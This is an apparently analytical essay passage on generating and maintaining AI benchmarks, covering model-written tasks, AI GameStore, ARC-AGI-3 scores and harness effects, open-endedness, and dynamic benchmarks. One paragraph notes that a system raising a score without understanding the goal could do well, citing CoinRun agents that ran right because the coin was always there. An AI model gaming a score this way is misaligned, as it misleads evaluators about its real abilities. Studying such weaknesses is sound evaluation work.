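With GPT-4o as both writer and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed this check, which fell into 25 groups. About 20% of proposals were still passing at the end, compared with 27% over the whole run, so passing tasks were slowly becoming rarer. Runs with different random seeds produced much the same final collection. Lu and colleagues welcome this consistency because it suggests the method gives a stable picture of a model. It also suggests that GPT-4o had a characteristic family of tasks.

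Replacing the writer changed the results more. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as writer and GPT-4o still as subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. They covered most of the topics in the earlier collection and added others, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. The writer also judges which of its proposals are new, so some of the increase may only reflect more lenient judging by Claude. Lu and colleagues recommend using several writers, which should widen the family of tasks as long as the writers don't all have the same gaps.

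Other counts show why a test needs a check for repetition. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) describes an evaluation in which language models wrote 420 questions for each other. Merging exact copies and paraphrases left 346 distinct tasks, so more than a sixth were repeats. Only one question was a word-for-word copy from any of three well-known benchmarks. In *League of LLMs* (2025), about 5% of the five-word sequences in model-written mathematics questions also appeared in established tests. Its system compares each new question with a store of old ones and rotates topics to limit repetition. Low overlap is only weak evidence of new material, because a question with new wording can still have an old method of solution, like the school problems made from a template.

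A new task also has to make sense and have a correct answer. In a survey by Lu and colleagues, people judged 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. Code could check the answers to some tasks, but GPT-4o had to judge the others, and it was slightly too generous. It agreed well with people on easy tasks and less on very difficult ones. The scores are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which is a problem for tests meant to keep up with improving systems.

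Studies of existing benchmarks also provide evidence for involving people. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of tests in Icelandic, found a clear difference in quality between tests that people had helped to create, translate or check and tests that they had not. In the *BenchMarker* (2026) audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, questions that teachers had written for students had fewer writing flaws than those written automatically or by crowdworkers. But the teachers' questions were also more likely to be online already, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites.

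Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *EnvHarness* that developers who use model-written environments for training have to generate far more than they need and discard most of them, and still cannot be sure that the rest are correct. They instead alter environments that people have built and keep the original scoring. For example, in a task to put a clean mug on a desk, their program can first hide the mug in a drawer so that the system has to search for it. In their experiments with software repairs, training on more of the original environments or on model-written ones eventually stopped helping, while training on the altered ones continued to help. The method's inventors made this comparison themselves, but it suggests that a program can produce more useful training tasks by varying human-made ones than by writing new ones from scratch.

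### Bringing in material from outside

Chollet had proposed a more radical remedy in 2019. A "teacher" program would try to invent tasks that were new and challenging but still solvable, and "student" programs would evolve to solve harder and harder ones. This resembles POET, which he mentions. But he added that the teacher should also take in material from outside itself, such as from the real world. He assumed this source would be too complex for any short description to capture, and thought it would keep the supply of tasks open-ended. Tasks modelled on real human problems would also encourage abilities useful outside the test.

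The inequality for description length shows what the external source adds. If the generator G receives outside material along the way, the bound becomes

K(task t) ≤ K(G) + K(material received so far) + K(t) + c.

A million rounds of self-improvement can add only about 30 bits. A page of text has about 2,000 characters, so it can add up to 16,000 bits, twice the length of the maze program. Most text can be compressed, so a typical page adds less than that, but still far more than 30 bits, and further pages can add more.

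However, Chollet's condition is too weak as he states it. An instrument that records radioactive decay also draws on the real world, and no short program could reproduce its readings, but a generator could use them only as another random seed. To improve a test, the outside material has to add structure that the generator lacked, such as a rule, a goal or a kind of object.

Jiang and colleagues describe a way to bring in such material. An inner loop trains a system on the tasks that a generator can currently produce, and an outer loop keeps extending the generator. They imagine a virtual assistant that does errands on the web. Its developers look for websites where it fails, collect examples of people using them, and add those sites to the simulator in which it trains. When people invent a new kind of website, the developers can add that too. People can also change the seed environments that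 guide the search, so the generator's standard of relevance can change over time.

The outer loop has to look for material actively. If the assistant finds good deals on Amazon, it will visit Amazon more often, and most of the data it collects will come from there. Training on that data will make it better at using Amazon and even less likely to go elsewhere. A test could go wrong in the same way if the tester took tasks only from records of what the assistant already does. The assistant would score very well on a narrow range of errands, and nobody would discover which sites it avoids.

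### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built a test from games people design for each other. The group includes Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the C-test. They want to sample from the games that people could invent rather than from all computable tasks, most of which would be games that nobody would build or enjoy. They argue that people create games to practise skills they need in life. New games also keep appearing without effort from the test's designers.

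They began with 7,500 entries from the Apple App Store (the 100 most popular games in each of five categories in 15 countries) and 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. From these, they used a language model to select 100 games that would work within a few minutes of play, produce a score, run in JavaScript and be playable without the kind of specialised knowledge that poker requires.

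Using the original games would have raised copyright and software compatibility problems, so another language model wrote a new version of each game from its description. A program tested the code for faults. One of the researchers then played the game and told the model in plain English what to fix, which took nearly five rounds on average. Each game took about half an hour to make. Other people compared clips of the new and original versions and rated the similarity of their rules and mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games.

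The researchers tested 106 people and seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each, so about ten people played each game. The models could not keep up in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose their moves. The researchers set the median human score on each game at 100 and combined the results using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. The best model scored 8.5, and the models took more than ten times as long as people. The differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

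A few very low scores can sharply lower a geometric mean. The models scored below 1 on 30% to 40% of the games, and the researchers raised every score below 1 to 1. A model that scored 30 on two thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 9.7 and an ordinary average of about 20. The models were still well behind people on most games, including slow puzzles where quick reactions hardly matter. Newer models would probably do better.

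Ying and colleagues give several reasons not to automate the whole process. Games generated entirely by a program may be unplayable, unrepresentative of the games people play, or without meaningful structure. They may also drift away from what matters to people, so that a score on them measures little of interest. Ying and colleagues try to prevent this by starting from successful games and having people refine the copies. The method therefore depends on human labour, but half an hour per game is little compared with the time needed to design one from scratch.

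### Where the limit goes

A test like AI GameStore escapes part of the regress argument because next year's popular games may have rules that nobody working on it has thought of, so the test can gain structure that was not in its program. A new game may be a new kind of task rather than another maze of a known kind, which is all a new random seed would produce. A language model takes in new material this way only until the date its training text ends. After that, it is a fixed generator with a very long description, unless someone gives it new documents.

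The variety of the test now depends on the source. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a small example in which a program writes a fixed number of questions from each chapter of a textbook. Experts read every question from a random tenth of the chapters and found no duplicates within any chapter, but the questions from short chapters covered fewer topics. App shops are a much richer source than a textbook, but Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 games cover only a small part of what people play, mainly casual games that are quick to learn.

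The rule for selecting from the source matters just as much, and it is an ordinary finite program with its own constants. Every game in AI GameStore uses only the keyboard, can be paused, has several levels and gives a score that rises as the player makes progress. New releases will not change these features unless the rule changes. A system that does whatever raises the score could therefore do as well as one that understands the object of the game, much as the CoinRun agents that ran to the right did well while the coin was always on the right.

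The selection rule also affects how familiar the material is. A game usually needs time to collect 10,000 reviews, and by then players may have published guides and videos that end up in the training data of the next language models. A lower threshold would admit newer games but also more bad ones. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their versions private, which protects the code and the levels, but the copies closely follow the mechanics of the original games, which are public.

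Someone could revive the regress argument by counting the app stores, and everyone who makes games for them, as parts of a single generator. That version would rule out human examiners too. A more serious worry is that the stores may not stay independent of the systems under test. If game designers come to rely on language models for their ideas, the stores will fill up with games that those models could have produced.

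## The regress as a practical limit

Every source of test material eventually stops being informative, but some last much longer than others. This suggests a more moderate reading of the regress argument, in which a finite generator is useful for a limited time. A tester would then want to know how long a particular generator will stay informative about a particular system.

### What a useful life depends on

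Suppose a system needs N practice tasks from a generator to do as well on new tasks as on those it has practised, and its developers can get r tasks a year. The generator's useful life is then roughly N/r years. For the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on random mazes, N was about 128,000. A tester who kept the maze program secret and published 500 mazes a year would need 256 years to release that many. Developers with the code could generate the same number almost at once, or give the system a route-finding procedure and reduce N to zero.

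N depends on both the generator and the system. The generator's description length is only a rough guide to N, because Solomonoff's bound holds for an ideal predictor, and no amount of practice is known to help with the factoring generator, even though its description is short. N also depends on what the system already knows. The language models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLADDER needed only 2,000 examples to pass 80%, probably because they could already read the questions. The same generator can therefore stop being informative about one system while it is still informative about another.

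### Open-ended for whom, and for how long

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built this dependence into a definition. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer watches these things appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

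E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E stands for the average over any randomness. So there is always something less predictable still to come. The system is learnable if a longer history always helps, meaning that for t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once an observer has learned how often each shade appears, there is nothing more to learn. If somebody keeps switching the television to an unrelated channel, it fails the second condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

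The maze program fails the novelty condition too. It draws every maze independently in the same way, so an observer who has seen 1,000 mazes can expect to predict the 3,000th as well as the 2,000th. The same reasoning excludes any generator that draws its tasks independently from a fixed distribution, even Legg and Veness's sampler of random programs. The condition seems too strict for testing, because a tester only needs tasks from which the system can still learn, even if they don't become ever more surprising.

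Two qualifications make the definition more useful. The first is that open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student could, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. The second is that open-endedness depends on the time span, since a system can be open-ended for a month and then stop. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in XLand2, a generated world with 25 billion task variants. They treat successive versions of the agent as the items and a person as the observer. The agent kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, so a larger agent might have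 taken longer to exhaust the same tasks.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, takes nearly the opposite approach to XLand2, with only 135 games, all designed by people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the change was partly a response to generated practice material. A developer can have a model write more puzzles in the style of the earlier versions, solve them, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train on those. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones may contain little that is new to the model.

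The foundation believes this happened to both earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 was given one of the puzzles as a grid of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that the material included millions of generated puzzles.

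The foundation set up a small game studio to make the new version. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game combines several mechanisms, and later levels require the player to use them together. The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and try to make the games unlike existing video games. Ten members of the public try each game, and it qualifies only if at least two of them complete every level.

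The studio also tests novelty by program length. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient. Suppose the shortest solution to each game takes 1,000 lines. A program that solves both must also solve each one, so it can't be shorter than 1,000 lines, which is already half the total. The games would pass if the joint program took 1,100 lines, even though the second game then adds only 100 lines to the first. In practice the separate solutions will be longer than necessary, so the test can catch some pairs that share a lot.

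Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, at a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition, and very few people have access to them. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanisms, so practice on the public games should help less. Making these games takes labour. The foundation had planned hundreds, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and its designers often found it harder to think of ideas than to program them.

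### From 0.50% to 81.2%

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good human player takes h actions to finish a level and the AI system takes a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1% on the level. A system that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the human scores about 63% overall.

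When ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so capable at other things. On 3 September, a little over five months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%.

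That figure comes from the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to connect every model to the games. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, sets it beside the 99.9% that the same model scored with OpenAI's harness. Newer results show similar gaps. The table sets the September scores above those that the foundation released on 4 December, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them:

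| Model | Results released | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

An adapter lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, a change OpenAI had argued for in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning retained and its history compressed. The low scores in the spring may therefore have reflected poor memory between moves as much as an inability to work out new rules.

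The test still separated the leading models after eight months on ARC Prize's own harness, but scores with an adapter were close to the maximum after five months. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### What such histories cannot separate

ARC-AGI-2 lasted longer. ARC Prize launched it in March 2025, and that December the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize (2025) scored 37.6%. The winning score in its competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the 2026 score. The original ARC lasted longer still. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of its private puzzles, and the prize-winning score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%.

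These lifetimes don't show that the older tests were more open, because a test can also last longer when AI progress is slow or few people try to solve it. AI systems improved much faster in 2026 than in 2020, and companies had more reason to work on ARC once it was famous.

No generated benchmark seems to have a comparable public record, with dated scores from one leading model after another. CLADDER appeared in 2023, but nobody knows when its scores stopped being informative. XLand2's month is how long one agent trained continuously inside the generator, while ARC-AGI-3's eight months are calendar time during which different companies released different models. The two durations therefore don't show that 135 hand-made games are eight times as open as 25 billion generated ones.

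Even within one test, a rising score has several possible causes. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. The surrounding software may have improved, or some of the private games may have leaked. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared for its test, but it can't inspect a company's training data. To separate these causes, somebody would have to change one while holding the others fixed.

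### A score needs a stated population of tasks

Another problem with replacing a test whenever systems catch up with it is that the old and new scores measure performance on different populations of tasks, and there is no way to convert between them. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A few months later, its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, but the lower score does not show that the newer model was less capable.

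Chollet made a similar point in 2019. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, so a claim about how intelligent a system is means little without a specified scope. He thought human intelligence has a limited scope too.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word intelligence and measure generality, which they define as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

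E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q.

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The paper rejects the assumption that one fixed set of tasks can permanently represent ability. In its example, an engineer who expects only handball and badminton builds a robot that fails at polo, while an engineer who designs for all three sports does better. The second engineer succeeds because Q includes polo, but neither robot has been prepared for cricket. Generality in this sense is always relative to Q, so a score under a different Q measures something else.

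Dhar and colleagues also derive how reliable such a score is when a tester samples n kinds of task with m examples of each. One part of the error shrinks as m grows. Another shrinks only as n grows, so generating more examples with fresh seeds doesn't reduce it. Their final formula, in which the error falls with the product of m and n, leaves out this second part, and I see no justification for that in general. For example, if a system is perfect at half of all kinds of task and useless at the rest, its average score on 10 randomly chosen kinds has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, even with a million examples of each. With 100 kinds, the standard error falls to 5 points.

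A fixed generator has the advantage of providing new questions from an unchanging population. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, keep their generator's distribution the same at every stage of testing, so that any change in score is due to the system. Such scores are comparable because the family of questions is closed, which is the property criticized in the regress argument. A tester who wants to track progress and look for generality could keep one generator unchanged and add new ones beside it, running some older systems on both.

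### When a changing test stops helping

Some organisers update a benchmark continuously. People look for the latest model's mistakes and add them to the collection, and developers train on the enlarged set. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether this process keeps producing better models. Their assumptions favour the process. In each round, developers find a classifier whose error on the current collection is at most ε, and the people checking it find its mistakes in exactly the proportions in which they occur among all cases of interest. There is also a perfect classifier to find.

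If developers could reach zero error every time, three rounds would be enough. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at least two of the three would be right about any case, and a majority vote would never fail. If each round allows a small error ε, mistakes can overlap. When the starting collection is similar to the full population, the vote's error after three rounds is of the order of ε². For ε = 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring a constant factor.

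Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of rounds, and no weighting of the votes, is guaranteed to bring the error below ε²/8, about 1 in 3,200 for the same ε. As the collection fills with new difficult cases, a classifier can use its permitted errors on cases that earlier classifiers got right. The proof only shows that a bad sequence is possible, so the researchers also ran simulations with a set of images and a set of sentence pairs. Zero error was attainable in both, but the process didn't reach it, and runs that started badly generally stayed bad.

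Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10% of cases have yes-or-no labels chosen by coin toss. Any classifier will get about half of them wrong, or 5% of all cases. If it makes real mistakes on another 2%, about five sevenths of the errors that people find will be meaningless, and the benchmark will fill up with cases that nobody can learn.

The proposed remedy is to use the three-round process as a building block. The organiser runs it once, collects the majority vote's mistakes, uses them in a second run, and then does the same for a third. A final vote combines the three results. This takes nine rounds and reduces the error to the order of ε³, though one might hope for ε⁴. Shirali and colleagues warn that more layers may be too complicated to organise.

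These results are about improving models, and a benchmark can be a good measure without improving anything. They are still relevant to the regress argument because the process stalls even with human examiners who catch every mistake. The population of cases is fixed, and the process stalls because of imperfect learning and the way the organiser combines the results. The proof does not depend on the examiner being a short program.

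### Checks an evaluator can run

Besides waiting to see how long a generator lasts, an evaluator can withhold whole mechanisms as well as seeds. Suppose the designers of the maze program add locked doors, one-way passages, moving walls, ice on which the solver slides, and pairs of squares that teleport it. They publish the code for the first three and keep ice and teleporters private. If a system solves 95% of new mazes with the published mechanisms and 30% of mazes with ice, its skill depends heavily on mechanisms it could have practised.

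But the mazes with ice might simply be harder, so the evaluator should first try both kinds on people, or on systems that have practised neither. ARC-AGI-3 has this problem because its private games are harder than its public ones, although scoring against human players partly corrects for it.

The foundation ran a version of this check before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Averaging the two scores would have hidden this difference, so the results for each mechanism need to be reported separately.

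A second check is to test a solver on generators written by independent teams. Two teams could follow the same instruction, to write tasks about finding a route to an exit, without seeing each other's code. One might always put the exit in the bottom right corner, while the other might use several exits or a hexagonal grid. A solver that had only learned to head for the corner would do well on the first set and badly on the second. Hodel's and Moffitt's programs for the same ARC puzzles gave this kind of result by accident. Similar scores on both sets would be weaker evidence, since the teams may have made the same unstated assumption.

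The third check measures how quickly practice raises scores. The evaluator trains copies of one system on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, then tests each copy on new mazes from the same program and on route-finding tasks from the other team. Suppose the score rises from 40% to 95% on the new mazes but only from 30% to 34% on the other team's tasks. A gain of 55 points on mazes came with a gain of only 4 on the other tasks, so a high maze score is weak evidence of skill at other tasks. The scores on new mazes also give an estimate of N for that system. If training on 1,000 mazes is enough to produce a high score, the tester shouldn't publish the generator or let developers query it thousands of times.

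Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models. They could put solved mazes in the prompt or use an open model as a substitute, but neither shows exactly what the company's own training would achieve. A model that has already practised on similar mazes will start with a high score and improve little, which could look like general ability. The withheld mechanisms and the second team's tasks help to distinguish prior practice from general ability.

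### Tasks that nobody has thought of

A sceptic can answthat these checks cover only what somebody has already imagined. The designers thought of ice before they withheld it. The second team's hexagonal mazes are another finite family, and a third team would only add one more. If every team assumes that the solver can see the whole maze, comparing their tests won't reveal a system that fails when it can't.

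Sampling more kinds of task makes an estimate more precise for the population the evaluator samples from, but it does not establish anything for certain about kinds outside that population. AI GameStore has the same limit at any given moment, since it can use only games that exist.

Evaluators can partly address this limit by keeping a frozen copy of a system and testing it two years later on tasks that people invented in the meantime. The result shows how well the system's original score predicted its performance on those new tasks. If scores on withheld mechanisms turn out to be better predictors than scores on fresh seeds, evaluators have reason to rely on the withheld-mechanism scores for the next system. The evidence will always be about past surprises, and the next one may be different. A company may also withdraw the old model before anyone can run the comparison.
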